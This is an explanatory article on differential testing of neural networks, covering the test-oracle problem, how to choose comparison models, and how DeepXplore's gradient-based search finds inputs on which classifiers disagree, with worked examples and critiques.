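# Differential testing of neural networks: searching for inputs on which models disagree

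## What differential testing is and why disagreement can replace a correct answer

Differential testing finds errors in software by giving the same input to two or more programs that do the same job and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs has probably made a mistake, so a tester can find likely errors without knowing the correct output. Engineers developed the method for ordinary programs such as compilers. Since 2017, researchers have also used it on neural networks, whose behaviour is learned from examples rather than written as rules.

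### Classifiers, boundaries and seeds

Much of this work concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. To make a classifier, developers collect training data, which consists of examples labeled with the class they belong to. A learning procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes rules such as "if there are wheels, answer car". Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), who brought differential testing to neural networks in *DeepXplore*, point out that even a network's developers mostly do not know what rules it has learned.

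A classifier that sorts photographs into cars and faces can be pictured as a line on a sheet of paper, where each dot is a photograph. Photographs with more car features, such as wheels and headlights, lie further right, and those with more facial features, such as eyes and noses, lie higher. Cars gather at the lower right and faces at the upper left. The line runs from bottom left to top right, and the classifier answers "car" for every dot below it and "face" for every dot above it. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one answer to another. A real photograph consists of thousands of numbers, so the real space has thousands of dimensions instead of two and the boundary is a curved surface, but the definition is the same.

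Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and choose the class with the highest. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) defines the boundary as the place where two or more classes receive equal probabilities. An untidy 5 is close to the boundary between "5" and "6" if a digit classifier gives "6" almost as high a probability as "5".

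A second classifier has its own line on the same sheet. Its developers trained it on different photographs, so its line has a slightly different slope. The two lines nearly coincide, but between them are thin slivers where a dot lies below one line and above the other. A dot in a sliver is a disagreement input, an input to which the models give different answers, and the slivers together form the disagreement region. A search for such dots starts from a seed input, an existing input on which the models usually agree. In Pei and colleagues' worked example, the seed is a picture of a red car, which both networks classify as a car. The search alters the picture step by step, which moves the dot across the sheet, and succeeds when the dot has crossed one line but not the other.

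### The oracle problem

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) calls evaluating the result of a test the "ugliest problem in testing." To judge whether a classifier labeled a photograph correctly, for example, a tester needs a way to know the correct label. Anything that tells testers the correct output for an input is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. A precise written specification can serve as an oracle, but according to the survey, most testers in industry don't have one, so someone has to check the outputs by hand.

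The usual oracle for a classifier is a label that a person has supplied. Labelled collections are finite, though, so nobody has written down the right output for a new image or document, and labelling it can be slow even for experts. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that detects malicious programs. A security professional will have trouble telling whether a file is harmful without running it, and running it safely under observation takes too much time and computing to do for large numbers of files. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), which discusses machine-made text data, makes the more general point that for many systems the only way to know whether an output is right is to redo what the system did.

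Ordinary programs sometimes fail visibly, by crashing. As McKeeman remarks, a crash is never the right answer, so a tester can count each crash as a failure without knowing the correct output. A classifier that mistakes a face for a car gives no such signal, because it returns "car" in the same form as when it is right.

### From pseudo-oracles to neural networks

In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed a way to test what they called non-testable programs, which people write because they do not know the answer. The tester compares the program's output with that of a pseudo-oracle, a second program for the same task. Barr and colleagues stress that the second program must be developed independently, for instance by another team or in another programming language. The pseudo-oracle may itself be faulty, so its output cannot be taken as the correct answer. Engineers of fault-tolerant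 systems apply a related idea, called N-version programming, while a system is running. Several versions compute the answer, and a vote decides which output to use.

McKeeman's group at Digital Equipment Corporation automated the comparison to test C compilers, the programs that translate C source code into machine instructions. A generator wrote random test programs at seven levels of quality, from arbitrary strings of characters to valid programs resembling real ones. Several compilers received each test. If all of them produced code that gave the same result, a script discarded the test. If the results differed, another script shortened the test, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, and a person examined what remained. Shortening could take 10,000 compilations or more, but it used computer time to save human effort. The tests exposed one compiler that treated the constant 1.1 as false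 and another that rejected the legal expression 1 == 1 == 1. Most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers, not in Digital's own. The approach is now routine in parts of the industry. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, a study at Google by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, found hundreds of teams using it to compare a modified program with its predecessor. The engineers surveyed liked that it needs no oracle in advance but complained of noisy results.

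Differential testing in machine learning can compare either code or trained networks. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) report in *Machine Learning Testing* that Alebiosu and colleagues compared the code of two standard learning algorithms, finding 16 faults across 7 implementations of Naive Bayes and 13 across 19 implementations of k-nearest neighbour. Implementations of the same algorithm are supposed to compute the same thing, so a difference points to a programming mistake. DeepXplore compared trained networks. Even when their code has no bugs, two networks can learn different rules from different examples, so some disagreement is normal. It is still informative, because if one self-driving car turns left where others turn right, Pei and colleagues argue, one of them is likely to be wrong.

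### Four cells

Suppose two models give answers f(x) and g(x) to an input x that has one correct answer, y. If f(x) ≠ g(x), the two answers cannot both equal y, so at least one model is wrong. The tester needs to know that y exists but not what it is. If f(x) = g(x), both models may be right, or both may have made the same mistake.

Every input therefore falls into one of four cells. The invented counts below are for two models that sort 1,000 photographs into cars, faces and dogs.

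| Cell | Example answers for a photograph of a car | Visible to the tester as | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | car, car | agreement | 930 |
| Exactly one wrong | car, face | disagreement | 45 |
| Both wrong, different answers | face, dog | disagreement | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | face, face | agreement | 20 |

The tester sees two numbers, 50 disagreements and 950 agreements. Each of the 50 contains at least one mistake, and finding them took no labels. The 20 photographs in the last row are shared errors, cases in which the compared models all give the same wrong answer, and they lie unmarked among 930 correct agreements. Had there been 200 of them and 750 correct agreements, the tester would have seen exactly the same 50 and 950. So the comparison gives no information about the size of the last cell, which in practice only labels or some other outside check can supply. (With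 just two classes the third row is empty, since two models that are both wrong about a car can only both have answered "face".)

How many useful mistakes the comparison finds also depends on which model the tester cares about. Suppose that of the 45 inputs in the second row, the first model is wrong on 25 and the second on 20. The first model then makes 25 + 5 + 20 = 50 mistakes, and comparison reveals 30 of them. The other 20 disagreements are mistakes by the second model alone. Somebody still has to look at each disagreement and decide which model is wrong, as McKeeman's group had to with its compilers, but they only have to check 50 photographs instead of 1,000.

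This argument requires each input to have one correct answer. McKeeman warned of false alarms because the C standard leaves some choices open, so two compilers may differ while both obey it. Similarly, a photograph of a driver leaning out of a car has no single correct label for a classifier that must choose between "car" and "face". *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which counts an input as fault-revealing when two models predict differently, recommends this criterion when true labels are "ambiguous or unavailable". The argument above supports using it only when a correct label exists but nobody has supplied it, because disagreement then proves that at least one model is wrong. If the label is ambiguous, both models may have given a defensible answer.

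### Why the search goes to the edges

A tester could run many unlabelled photographs through both models and keep those on which they differ. Good models will agree on most of the photographs, because most lie far from both models' decision boundaries. The models disagree only on inputs between the two boundaries, so a search that generates new inputs tries to move them into that region.

Testers of ordinary software have also long used boundary value testing, which tries inputs at the limits of a specified range because programmers tend to make mistakes there. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, give the example of a registration form that must accept login names of 6 to 15 characters. The lengths to try are 5, 6, 15 and 16, plus the empty name. They list ten ways of getting the lower limit wrong by typing the wrong comparison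 sign, and testing only lengths 5 and 6 catches eight of them.

Now suppose that nobody had written the rule down, and the tester had only two forms by different programmers, one accepting names of up to 15 characters and the other up to 14. The forms disagree only at length 15. A tester who drew lengths at random between 1 and 100 would find it about once in a hundred tries, while one who searched for the length at which each form starts rejecting names would find it quickly. If both programmers had stopped at 14, the forms would agree on every name, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

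Testers of neural networks are in that second situation. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) distinguishes expected boundaries, which come from a specification or an analysis of what the program should do, from actual boundaries, where the finished program changes its behaviour. Boundary value testing checks whether the two coincide. A network has many actual boundaries, but no specification defines the pixel values at which an image should stop being classified as a car. Differential testing replaces the missing expected boundary with the actual boundary of a second network. Where the two boundaries differ, at least one is misplaced, provided the inputs between them have a correct answer.

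The other difference is the size of the input. For a function that adds two whole numbers, Weissl and colleagues count five useful test values for each number (the smallest, the largest, their immediate neighbours and one in the middle), which makes 5² = 25 combinations. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixel values, so testing five values for each would require 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, combinations. The boundary between a 5 and a 6 also doesn't lie at the extremes of single pixels. The models' outputs therefore have to guide the search.

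A single model is enough to find a boundary between behaviours. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes DeepJanus, a tool that collects pairs of similar inputs on which one system behaves differently. Each pair shows where the boundary is, but a person must judge whether it is in the right place. Another common approach reports a fault when a small alteration to the input changes the model's answer, which is sound only if the alteration cannot have changed the correct answer too. With two models, the alteration can be larger because both receive the same altered picture. It can even turn a car into something else, as long as the result is still recognisably one thing. The search does not guarantee this, because the region between "car" and "face" also contains pictures that are neither. On those pictures, a disagreement shows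 only that the two networks generalise differently to inputs they were never meant to handle.

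## Choosing the models to compare

Comparing models cannot reveal errors they share, so the choice of pseudo-oracle determines which mistakes a search can find in the target (the model under test). A tester can retrain the target's architecture (its arrangement of layers and connections) from a different random start, use a different architecture, train on different data, or use a model from another supplier.

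In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) measured how much the first three choices matter. They compared ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with other models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their main comparison used only models of similar accuracy (74 to 78%). For each pair, they measured the share of photographs that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. The share was 8.5% for a retrained copy of ResNet-50 and at most 11% when training settings such as the learning rate were changed. It was 10 to 15% for other architectures and 12 to 23% for models trained on other collections. The highest figures came from models trained on other collections that were also trained to match pictures with captions instead of predicting labels.

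### What each choice can expose

Training starts from random numbers and usually presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different networks. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports two such runs that earned identical scores on 1,000 test items but disagreed on 17 of them. According to *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' risk, the decisions that vary between runs are mostly near the decision threshold, and fewer vary when the models have more training data. A retrained copy is therefore good at exposing borderline inputs where the target's answer depended on chance in training. It will miss errors that every copy makes because of the shared data or design, such as those caused by a training set with no photographs of cars in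 snow.

Comparing models with different architectures can expose a clue that one relies on and another cannot use. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) created an artificial example by changing two pixels in the centre of images of handwritten 3s and 7s. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so together they predicted the digit perfectly. A linear model cannot use this clue because it only adds up weighted pixel values, but a quadratic model can because it also multiplies pixels together. Tampering with the two pixels then fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, so comparing them would have revealed the shortcut. The comparison would not reveal a mistake in the labels, since both models learned from the same labels.

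Comparing the target with a model trained on different data can reveal gaps in the target's training data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with CLIP, which was trained on a separately collected set of captioned pictures, and found that CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. Changing only the architecture produced no such pattern by subject. Using different data can also reveal wrong labels. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which they had relabelled 30% of the 9s as 1s. They searched for images that the first classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to them, and so identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. This test favoured the method because one data set was known to be clean. Comparing two models will not reveal wrong labels that both data sets contain,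 or kinds of picture that both lack.

A model from a different supplier may differ in all these respects at once, but the tester usually can't tell how much. Many developers adapt a public model, for example by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on new data), pruning it (removing connections) or distilling it (training a new model to imitate it). Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, argue that these methods largely preserve the original's decision boundary and can also pass on its defects. Two products with different names may therefore come from the same original model, and even models with no shared origin can make errors on the same inputs.

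Li and colleagues also offer a way to check whether two models are related that needs only the suspect model's outputs. Their tool takes 100 ordinary images and slightly alters each one to change the output of one of the models. It then measures how much each model's output changes between the two versions of each image. Related models should show a similar pattern of large and small changes. The tool picked out 132 of 144 related pairs from among unrelated ones. In the 12 pairs it missed, one model had a different design and had learned only from the other's answers. So even when a tester finds no sign that two models are related, the second may still have learned some of the target's mistakes as if they were correct labels.

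An outside model's list of classes may also differ from the target's. One model in Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' collection had learned a different set of categories, which they translated into ImageNet's. It scored 65.6%, while a related model further trained on ImageNet scored 82.9%. When categories are translated this way, some disagreements between the models may come from errors in the translation.

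### How closely the boundaries match

Tramèr and colleagues made the first quantitative comparison of different models' boundaries. They moved in a straight line from a test image and recorded where each model's prediction changed. They used three kinds of direction: towards the nearest image of another class, towards an image altered to fool the model, and at random. For most pairs of models, the image was further from either boundary than the two boundaries were from each other. The main exception was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, whose boundary was much further from the others' in the direction that fooled it. With two neural networks for handwritten digits, the boundary was on average 1.64 units from the image in the direction that fooled the model, and the gap between the boundaries was 0.32, about a fifth of that. A search for disagreements therefore has to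 move fairly far from its seed input and stop in the narrow gap between the boundaries.

The strip where models disagree seems to widen away from real images. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the boundaries of large ImageNet models line up well close to a photograph, but further out the models assign different labels, even when all of them are ResNets. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) measured how often two networks agree in the region between photographs. They took three random photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, had both networks classify 2,500 mixtures of the three, and repeated this for 500 sets of three.

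Retrained copies of ResNet-18 disagreed on 13 to 20% of the mixtures, depending on the training algorithm, although each copy misclassified only 4 to 7% of ordinary test photographs. Copies of a vision transformer, a design that cuts the picture into patches, disagreed on 25 to 30%, but they were also much less accurate, which leaves more room for disagreement. Somepalli and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors over the image, all had similar boundaries. Three non-convolutional designs, including the transformer and a fully connected network, had boundaries that differed from these and from one another. A tester whose target is a ResNet therefore gains less from adding a second convolutional network than the difference in name suggests. However, most of the mixtures are not valid inputs, so these percentages describe the boundaries but are little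 guide to how many real faults a pair of models would expose.

The training method matters as well. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far boundaries lie from test images and how sharply they curve. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to fool it, changed both far more than a new architecture or random start did. Because they measured each network's boundary separately, these results don show the gap between two boundaries, which can be equally distant from the images and equally curved without coinciding. In Tramèr and colleagues' results, that gap grew from 0.32 to 0.63 when one of the two networks had undergone adversarial training. Changing the training method may therefore be an easy way to get a more distinct pair of models from the same data and design.

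### Nearly identical models

Pei and colleagues tested how similar two models can be before a search for disagreements fails. They trained LeNet-1, a very small digit classifier, on the 60,000 images of the MNIST collection for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They then made variants that each differed from the original in one respect, and ran DeepXplore on each variant paired with the original. The table gives the average number of iterations, or small changes to the image, before the first disagreement input appeared, across 100 seed inputs. The search stopped after at most 1,000 iterations.

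| What differed | Smallest difference | | | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1: none found | 100: 616 | 1,000: 504 | 10,000: 257 |
| Filters per layer | 1: 70 | 2: 54 | 3: 33 | 4: 19 |
| Training epochs | 5: 454 | 10: 434 | 20: 349 | 40: 210 |

Adding one filter (a pattern detector in a convolutional network) to each layer made disagreements far easier to find than a difference of 10,000 training images did. Part of that effect may come from the random starting weights, which also change when filters are added. Pei and colleagues did not vary the starting weights alone.

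A tester with only one model can find disagreements by comparing it with a slightly altered copy, and a search can also work on two successive versions of a model. But the number of iterations measures how soon the first disagreement appears, not how many of the target's faults the pair can reveal. The variant with an extra filter learned from the same 60,000 images as the original, so a search that succeeds in 70 steps is no better at finding a labelling mistake than one that takes 600.

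The same reservation applies to DeepXplore's main experiments. Pei and colleagues used three networks for each task, which differed in design but mostly shared their training data. They considered it unlikely that all the networks would make the same mistake, because developers build and train most networks independently, but the shared data made their own networks less independent than that.

### Close relatives and weak models

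The most different model available isn't necessarily the best choice, because a model can differ from the target by being worse. The invented counts below compare two possible pseudo-oracles for a target that makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 photographs. One is a retrained copy of the target that also makes 50 mistakes, and the other is a much weaker model that makes 200.

| Photographs | Retrained copy | Weaker model |
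|---|---|---|
| Both right | 942 | 770 |
| Only the target wrong | 8 | 30 |
| Only the pseudo-oracle wrong | 8 | 180 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 40 | 15 |
| **Disagreements to check** | **18** | **215** |
| **Target's mistakes among them** | **10** | **35** |

Comparing the target with the copy produces a short list of photographs, more than half of them useful, but the list misses 40 of the target's 50 mistakes. Comparing it with the weaker model reveals 35 of the target's mistakes, but someone has to check 215 photographs to find them, and the target was right on the other 180.

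Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' figures show the same trade-off in real models. If d is the share of photographs that exactly one model gets right, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the target and the pseudo-oracle, then the share on which only the target is wrong is (d + e₁ − e₂)/2. Mistakes that both models make count equally in e₁ and e₂, so they cancel in e₁ − e₂. The table applies this formula to ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.2%. The last two columns are rounded.

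| Pseudo-oracle | Accuracy | Exactly one right | Only ResNet-50 wrong | Only pseudo-oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained | 76.2% | 8.5% | 4% | 4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (other architecture) | 76.9% | 11.4% | 6% | 5% |
| ALIGN (other data and objective) | 75.5% | 23.0% | 11% | 12% |
| CLIP-S, without ImageNet training | 63.3% | 26.8% | 7% | 20% |
| MPL (more data, much more accurate) | 90.2% | 17.4% | 16% | 2% |

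ResNet-50 is wrong on about 24% of the photographs. The retrained copy corrects it on 4%, and ALIGN, which is no more accurate than the copy, on 11%. CLIP-S disagrees more often than ALIGN but corrects fewer of the target's mistakes, because most of the extra disagreements are its own errors. MPL is the most useful by a wide margin. A model like that may be too large or slow to use in place of the target, but still be affordable for testing. (The table leaves out disagreements in which both models are wrong.)

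Without labels, the tester sees only the total number of disagreements, and CLIP-S looks better than MPL by that measure. A high count is therefore a poor reason to choose a pair. It makes more sense to find models that are at least as accurate as the target on the available labelled data, then choose the one whose training differs most from the target's.

### Adding a third model

When two models disagree, a third can break the tie, and the majority answer can serve as a provisional label. Pei and colleagues propose using this vote to label the images that DeepXplore generates, so that developers can train on them without human labelling. They added 100 generated images to the training data of three LeNet digit classifiers and trained the classifiers for five more epochs. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of randomly selected images or images altered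 to fool a network. This was a modest test on an easy task, and it does not show how often the vote was right.

A third model can also expose mistakes that the first two share. In the invented example, the target and its retrained copy give the same wrong answer on 40 photographs. Suppose a third model, trained on other data, is right on 25 of these and repeats the wrong answer on the other 15, but is also wrong on 30 photographs that the first two get right. The tester now has 55 new disagreements, and 25 of them are mistakes by the target that comparing the first two models missed. A majority vote is correct on the 30 and wrong on the 25, where the target and its copy outvote the only correct model. A second retrained copy in place of the third model would probably have repeated most of the 40 mistakes and so exposed few of them.

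The reliability of a majority vote depends on how independent the models are. If two of the three are closely related, the group is closer to two models than to three. When the model with the most different training is the only one that disagrees, its disagreements are worth checking by hand. With more than two classes, all three models may also give different answers, which leaves no majority.

When two very different models disagree, their confidence can sometimes help identify which one is right, which is part of a third model's role. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that when ResNet-50 and CLIP disagreed and one was right, the right one tended to be more confident. Confidence was almost no help when ResNet-50 disagreed with its retrained copy. Accordingly, combining the outputs of ResNet-50 and ALIGN raised accuracy to 83.4%, compared with 77.3% for ResNet-50 and its copy.

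## Searching with gradients: how DeepXplore works

After choosing the models, the tester needs inputs that fall between their decision boundaries. DeepXplore starts from a seed input and changes it in small steps, using the models' internal calculations to choose the direction of each step. It therefore needs full access to the models, including their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it a white-box method.

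The direction comes from a gradient. For an image classifier, the gradient of an output gives, for every pixel, how fast that output would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. Changing each pixel in proportion to its entry in the gradient raises the output, and repeating this many times is called gradient ascent. DeepXplore uses almost the same calculation that developers use to train networks, but it adjusts the picture and holds the weights fixed. Pei and colleagues report that computing one prediction and gradient for VGG-16, a large image classifier of the time, takes about 120 milliseconds on a graphics card that would need up to seven days to train it.

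### The algorithm

Write F_k(x)[c] for the probability that model k gives to class c when its input is x. The search then runs as follows.

1. Take an unlabelled seed x that all the models put in the same class, and call that class c.
2. Pick one of the models at random and call it model j.
3. Pick a neuron n that no earlier test has activated.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective (below) at x.
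5. Adjust the gradient so that the next step keeps the input realistic.
6. Add s times the adjusted gradient to x, where s is the step size.
7. Run every model on the new x. If model j now gives a different answer from the others, save x as a test, record which neurons it activated and move on to the next seed. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

The program cycles through the seeds until its tests have activated whatever share of the neurons the tester asked for. The objective it climbs is

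obj(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

The sum adds the scores that all the models except j give to class c. It keeps those models at their original answer. Without it, the search could lower every model's score for c together, and the models might all switch answers at about the same point.

Model j's score has a minus sign, so the objective rises as that score falls. The weight λ₁ sets how much lowering that score matters relative to keeping the other models' predictions the same. The objective doesn't specify which class model j should switch to or require the switch to be a mistake, so model j may be the one that classifies the altered picture correctly.

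The last part, f_n(x), is the output of neuron n. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from the previous layer into one number and passes it on. DeepXplore treats a neuron as activated when its output exceeds a threshold t, which was 0 in the main experiments. Pei and colleagues define the neuron coverage of a set of tests as the share of neurons that at least one test activates. In their small example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so its coverage is 0.625.

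DeepXplore modelled neuron coverage on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. A bug in a line that no test runs will stay hidden. Similarly, a network might misclassify a clown as a car because its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both active, a combination that ordinary test photographs rarely produce. Code coverage is useless for testing these networks, since ten random inputs ran every line of code for all the networks DeepXplore tested. The neuron term is meant to push the search towards unusual activity, so that it doesn't keep finding the same fault.

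### A search in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number x, and two models score class c as

F₁(x) = σ(4(x − 2)) and F₂(x) = σ(4(x − 2.4)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. Each model answers c when its score is above 0.5. Model 1's decision boundary is then at x = 2 and model 2's is at x = 2.4, and the disagreement region is the stretch between them.

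We start from the seed x = 3, let model 2 be model j, set both λ₁ and the step size to 1, and leave out the neuron term. The objective is then F₁ − F₂. Its gradient is the slope of F₁ minus the slope of F₂, and each curve has slope 4F(1 − F).

| x | F₁ | F₂ | Slope of F₁ | Slope of F₂ | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.071 | 0.305 | −0.234 |
| 2.77 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.171 | 0.611 | −0.440 |
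| 2.33 | 0.79 | 0.43 | | | stop |

At the seed, model 2's curve is steeper because its boundary is closer. Lowering x therefore reduces model 2's score more than model 1's, and the objective rises. After two steps, model 1 still predicts c but model 2 no longer does, so the search saves x = 2.33 as a disagreement input.

The random choice of j affects whether the search can succeed. If model 1 had been j, the objective would have been F₂ − F₁, and x would have moved the other way, to 3.23, then 3.34, and on without end, because no value of x makes model 1 reject c while model 2 accepts it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, boundaries can cross, like the two lines in the earlier picture of cars and faces. Both kinds of disagreement then exist, though a particular seed may still be badly placed for finding one of them. The published algorithm sets no limit on the number of steps per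 seed, but the test on nearly identical models stopped at 1,000.

The starting point also affects how long the search takes. At x = 5 both models assign c a probability close to 1 and both curves are nearly flat, so the first step is about 0.0001 long. From there the search needs roughly 2,600 steps to reach the disagreement region, which is only 2.6 away.

### What the settings change

In the example, the search climbs towards the peak of F₁ − λ₁F₂. With λ₁ = 1, the peak is at x = 2.2, in the middle of the disagreement region. With λ₁ = 0.5, it moves to x = 2.44, where the scores are 0.85 and 0.54. Both models still predict c there, so the search stops just short of a disagreement. With λ₁ = 2, the peak is at x = 1.96, where neither model predicts c.

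Setting λ₁ too high does less harm than setting it too low. A search with small steps has to cross the disagreement region on its way to 1.96, and it stops as soon as it gets there. However, when λ₁ = 2 and the step size is 1, the search goes from 3 to 2.46 and then to 0.96, jumping over the region.

Adding models has the same effect as lowering λ₁. If a third model had the same boundary as model 1, its score would also count towards the sum, and with λ₁ = 1 the peak would again be at 2.44. Pei and colleagues compared three networks at a time in their main experiments, which may be why a λ₁ above 1 often found disagreements faster. They measured the average time to the first disagreement for λ₁ of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The search was fastest at 3 for the handwritten-digit networks (0.17 seconds, against 0.28 at 0.5), at 2 for the networks that detect malicious PDF files (0.05 seconds, against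 0.13), and at 1 for Android apps.

A larger step size can speed up the search, but it can also overshoot the disagreement. In the one-dimensional example with λ₁ = 1, a step size of 0.1 takes 15 steps instead of two to reach a disagreement, and a step size of 10 jumps to 0.66, past both boundaries. Pei and colleagues' ImageNet networks show the same trade-off, with the first disagreement taking 9.3 seconds to find at a step size of 0.01, 1.06 seconds at 10 and 6.66 seconds at 100. The best step size depends on the task, and the search on the digit networks was fastest at 0.01.

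Raising λ₂ directs more of each step towards activating a new neuron and less towards separating the models. Pei and colleagues timed the search with λ₂ between 0.5 and 3. Every task took longer as λ₂ rose, and the PDF search went from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds. They conclude that 0.5 tends to be the best value, but it was the smallest they timed, and their main experiments mostly used 0.1.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

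A search like this can produce pictures that no camera would take, because it can change every pixel separately. DeepXplore prevents some of these pictures by adjusting the gradient before each step so that the step preserves a required property. The seed is realistic and already has that property, so if every step preserves it, the final input has it too.

For images, Pei and colleagues used three such rules:

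- **Lighting.** Every pixel must change by the same amount. The program averages the gradient over the whole picture and uses the average to decide whether to brighten or darken it.
- **One rectangle.** Only pixels inside a single small rectangle may change, as if something were blocking part of the camera. The program can place the rectangle anywhere.
- **Specks of dirt.** The program picks several tiny square patches and may only darken them, which imitates dirt on the lens.

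Apart from a set of illustrations, all the image experiments used only the lighting rule, which makes the one-dimensional example more realistic than it looks. Under this rule every pixel has to change by the same amount, so the search moves along a single line from darker to brighter images, and x is the brightness. The gradient does little more than determine whether to brighten or darken the image. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each picture has at most 510 other versions, and a tester could try them all. The gradient saved time in these experiments but wasn't essential. It matters much more for the rectangle and the specks, where the program also has to decide which pixels to change and by how much.

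The Android networks classify an app as malicious or harmless from 545,333 yes-or-no features. DeepXplore may change only features from the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and the permissions it needs. It may add entries but not remove them, since an app that loses a permission might stop working. In one published example, a malicious app was classified as harmless after the search added three entries, one of them for Bluetooth. The app's code stays the same, so a malicious app remains malicious. The rule therefore preserves both the correct answer and the realism of the input, which the image rules cannot guarantee.

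For PDF files, the networks use 135 features, such as file size and the number of fonts. DeepXplore rounds its changes to whole numbers and follows restrictions from earlier research on evading PDF malware detectors.

These rules cover only a few of the ways real inputs vary. In a later version of their paper, Pei and colleagues note that it is hard to compute a gradient for snow or rain, and that simulating the shadows of other objects is an open problem. One way around this is to use an image generator. *DiG IN Diffusion Guidance for Investigating Networks Uncovering Classifier Differences* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, to generate images for which one classifier is highly confident of a class and another is not. This is close to DeepXplore's aim with two models and no neuron term, but the changes can involve shapes and textures as well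 as brightness.

### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. For each run they drew 2,000 seeds at random from the test data. The search moves to the next seed as soon as it finds a disagreement, so one pass through the seeds can produce at most 2,000 disagreements. The table also gives the shortest average time to a first disagreement of the settings they tried.

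| Task | Networks | Disagreements found | Shortest time to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 0.17 s |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 1.06 s |
| Steering a car | Three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 0.50 s |
| Malicious PDF files | Three networks with 2 to 4 hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 0.05 s |
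| Malicious Android apps | Three networks with 2 hidden layers | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 5.8 s |

The three digit networks have error rates of about 1.7%, 1.4% and 1.0% on the test set. At least one network must be wrong whenever they disagree on a correctly labelled image, so comparing their answers on 2,000 unaltered images would find at most about 82 disagreements (4.1%). DeepXplore's search found ten to twenty-four times as many.

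The counts vary a lot even within one task. LeNet-4 has more than twice as many disagreements as LeNet-5, although both classify digits with similar accuracy. Pei and colleagues do not explain the gap. If each count comes from a run in which that network was model j, the one-dimensional example suggests a possible reason. The search does well when model j's boundary is the closest to the seeds, but may climb in the wrong direction when another model's boundary is closer.

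If the search starts from a seed and finds no disagreement, that is weak evidence that the models agree around that seed, because the gradient only describes the immediate surroundings of the current input. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a local search like this cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

The search also helped to find nearly all the wrong labels in the experiment with 9s relabelled as 1s. Pei and colleagues picked out the training images closest to the generated ones using structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark instead of single pixels. They do not state how many correctly labelled images this also picked out, and someone cleaning a real dataset would need that number to estimate how much checking to expect. In this experiment, unlike in the main results, they had planted the faults themselves, so they could compare what the search found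 with a known answer.

### Disagreements counted as errors

Pei and colleagues describe the disagreements in the table as thousands of "erroneous behaviors". No one checked them individually, so calling them all erroneous assumes that every altered input still has one correct answer.

The lighting rule doesn't ensure this, because it allows the search to brighten a picture until every pixel reaches 255 and the picture is completely white. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the published code of DeepXplore and a related tool, DeepTest, and found that many of the driving scenes came out completely white but kept their original labels. No driver could choose a steering angle from such a picture, so a disagreement between two networks on it doesn't show a fault in either. The paper doesn't give separate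 numbers for the two tools, so we don't know how many of DeepXplore's 5,516 steering disagreements this affects.

Steering raises another difficulty because the networks output an angle, not a class, and two slightly different angles may both keep the car on the road. A disagreement is convincing when the angles are far apart. In Pei and colleagues' best-known example, a network steers left along a bend but turns right into the guardrail when the same picture is slightly darker. A person can see at once that the road hasn't changed and that the second answer is wrong.

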